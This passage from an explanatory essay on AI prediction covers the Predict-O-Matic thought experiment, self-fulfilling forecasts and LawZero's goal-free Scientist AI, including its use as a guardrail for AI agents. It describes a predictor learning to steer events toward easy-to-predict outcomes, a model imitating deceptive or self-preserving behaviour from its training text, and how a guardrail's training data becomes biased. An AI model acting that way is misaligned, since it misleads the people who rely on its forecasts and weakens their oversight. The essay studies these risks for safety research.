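Some AI researchers instead want to keep the predictor separate from the world, at least in what it is trained to do. They have discussed the difficulties using an imagined machine called Predict-O-Matic, which learns to predict whatever its owners ask about. After each outcome, training changes the machine so that its answer would have been closer to what happened.

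If people act on the machine's answers, more than one answer could come true. The worry is that the machine will learn to steer events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. One reply is that the training only shows the machine what it should have answered and doesn't reward it for what its answer caused. *Reinforcement learning* would, because it strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. A more speculative worry is that different strategies might compete inside the machine, and one could win by causing events that only it had predicted. The discussion didn't settle how likely this is.

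Removing the reward for steering doesn't stop forecasts from affecting events. In the earlier example, voters favour whichever candidate is ahead in the forecast, so forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent would all come true. A forecaster who replaces each forecast with the latest result will end up at 80 per cent if he starts at 52, and at 20 per cent if he starts at 48. His starting point decides who wins, even though he has no preference between the candidates.

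### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into a system's intelligence, its range of available actions, and its preferences about what happens. They want to build a highly intelligent system with few available actions and no preferences.

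The design combines a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, with an *estimator*, which gives probabilities. The generator may produce misleading arguments, so it can act only with the estimator's approval. The estimator is therefore the part that most needs to be neutral.

Training the estimator on text written by people is risky because people write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a model that imitates them may pick up their aims. The designers therefore add the source to each claim. "The Earth is flat" becomes a statement that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat, which is true even though the original claim is false. A million such posts would teach the estimator about the people who wrote them, without necessarily leading it to treat the claim as true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this also keeps the estimator from learning to imitate deceptive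 or self-preserving behaviour in its training text.

The other main safeguard is *consequence invariance*. Training must never depend on whether a prediction led to good or bad results in the world, by anyone's standard. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and any training that rewards the estimator for making its later predictions easier. The estimator starts with random parameters, which are very unlikely to contain a coherent goal, and training is then supposed to avoid producing one.

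The project's formal paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), imposes this requirement on the training, not on the predictor. A predictor can make lopsided errors by accident, and an untrained one almost certainly will.

To show what an invariant predictor could not do, the paper considers a predictor whose outputs push an object left or right along a line. To steer the object towards position 3, the predictor would have to push right whenever the object was below 3 and left whenever it was above, so it would push right at both 2 and −2. But an invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it pushes right at 2, it must push left at −2. It therefore can't steer towards 3. The argument doesn't exclude steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Because the requirement applies only to training, a finished predictor could also favour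 one side by mistake, though the training should prevent any systematic pressure to do so.

### What remains once people act on the answers

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that an estimator will make systematic errors if it ignores how its forecasts affect what it predicts, but that if it accounts for this effect, it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

One proposal is to train the estimator only on conditional questions, such as how likely an event would be if the estimator output a given number. For the campaign to save the village shop, the right answers would include a 60 per cent chance of success if the website published 60 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance if it published 100 per cent.

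Both answers are true whichever forecast the website publishes, so they are prediction-independent as long as nobody reacts to the conditional answers themselves. The estimator does not pick a forecast, so it cannot pick one for its effects. Someone else has to decide which forecast to publish.

Such answers are hard to learn because each campaign has only one published forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of these answers an open problem and say the work as a whole is still under way.

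LawZero also wants to use the estimator as a guardrail for other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor estimates the likely consequences. Suppose the predictor gives a 3 per cent chance of serious harm, and the company blocks anything above 1 per cent. The company never installs the patch, so nobody learns whether 3 per cent was right. If the company later retrains the predictor on installed patches, the training data will include only patches with estimates of 1 per cent or lower. This is the same problem as with the doctor who chose her patients, although the predictor has no goals. The company could avoid it by testing some of the blocked patches on an isolated copy of its network.

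A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has them. A trader could ask it how much money each of 1,000 possible trades would make, and have a simple program carry out the best one every minute. The predictor would not have the goal of making money, but the predictor and the program together would pursue profit, and their trades would move the prices it was predicting. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse their system and propose to restrict what the public can ask it. *AI Safety* adds that the predictor needs independent checks and controls. Whoever designs those controls has to model the trader, the program and the market as well as the predictor.
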